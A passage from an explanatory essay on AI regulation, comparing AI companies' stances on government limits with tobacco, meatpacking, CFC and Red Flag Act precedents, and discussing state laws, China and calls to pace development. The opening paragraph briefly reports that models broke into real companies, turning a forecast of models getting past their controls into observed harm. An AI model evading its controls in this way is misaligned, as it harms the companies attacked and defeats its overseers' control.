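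Kayser-Bril also wrote in April 2026 that the executives' claims relied more on films than on facts. Three months later, models had broken into real companies. The break-ins turned one of the forecasts, that models might get past their controls, into an observed harm, though they do not make extinction likely. Bommasani and colleagues had described early laboratory versions of this behaviour in 2025. Forecasts of larger harms remain hard to test. In 2025, some experts expected society-wide harm within months, while others thought it was decades away. The first theory of ozone loss was easier to test because it gave scientists a chemical process and an amount to look for.

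A more useful test is whether a company accepts a limit when it faces one. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe models, but when the government blocked its own, it obeyed while objecting to the evidence and the procedure. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but said such reviews should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive testing but did not want the government "picking the customers". Both companies' positions are consistent with sincere concern and also with wanting limits on terms that suit them, as was DuPont's support for limits on CFCs.

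Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan *regulatory capture*, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Lindsey describes a precedent in which large American meatpackers first opposed federal inspection but supported it in 1906, after the public lost trust in their products. They arranged for taxpayers to pay the inspectors, and the rules were harder on their smaller competitors. But the law also put inspectors inside the slaughterhouses, so a rule can favour its largest supporters and still protect the public.

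The charge of regulatory capture is less convincing for California's bills, which applied only to the biggest developers. SB 1047 had a $100 million threshold, and the main duties in SB 53 fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Still, more than 140 start-ups signed a letter against SB 1047, and critics feared that the risk of lawsuits would stop large developers from sharing the models that small firms build on. The White House accord is more open to capture than either bill, because the six signatories will meet to set the standards themselves.

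The comparison with the tobacco industry's manufactured doubt seems to fit disputes over present harms, such as addiction, better than warnings about catastrophe, which technology companies themselves have helped to spread. Kayser-Bril reports that in a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. Cigarette makers once made a similar argument.

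Bommasani and colleagues draw another comparison with tobacco, pointing out that weak federal rules on cigarettes overrode stronger state efforts. One South Dakota bill would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) describes a similar conflict over AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, and to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. The order did not cancel any law, and by early 2026 the new litigation task force had not sued any state.

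### Rivals and the pace of development

The December 2025 order stated its aim as "global AI dominance", and officials most often cite competition with China as the reason for avoiding limits. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. The United States and China may face a collective-action problem like the one over carbon dioxide emissions, with each moving fast only because it expects the other to.

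The argument is weaker if it ignores the rules that Chinese companies already face. Casper and colleagues list three sets of binding Chinese regulations on AI, including one on generative AI from 2023. They judge that China had fully adopted three of their 15 process rules by February 2025, compared with one for the United States. Some of these regulations serve censorship more than safety, so they may not slow the development of powerful models much.

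Opponents of limits often cite Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and set a speed limit of 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns. Carriage operators and railway companies had lobbied for it. Parliament dropped the flag and raised the limit to 14 miles an hour in 1896. Lindsey cites commentators who blame the 30-year delay for Britain losing its lead in cars to France, Germany and the United States, but does not try to prove it.

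The dates suggest a smaller effect. Carl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler introduced their petrol vehicles in Germany only in the mid-1880s, so the law mostly restricted heavy steam engines for its first 20 years and could have held back petrol cars for about a decade. The better criticism is that Parliament applied rules written for a 14-ton machine to a one-ton car. A fixed threshold for AI training could become outdated in the same way.

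Some safety rules put little burden on an industry. Bommasani and colleagues point out that American carmakers did not become less competitive when the United States required seat belts in new cars, nine years after Volvo introduced its modern belt. Unlike a seat belt, however, a pause in AI training would hold back the product itself. The seat belt rule also applied to every manufacturer selling in the United States, while an American law could not impose a pause on a Chinese laboratory.

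In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many of them probably own shares in their employers, so a slowdown could cost them money. There are few leading AI developers, and the negotiators who limited CFCs also dealt with fairly few chemical companies. Those companies' factories made a known product, whereas an outsider looking at a data centre cannot easily tell whether it is training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions.
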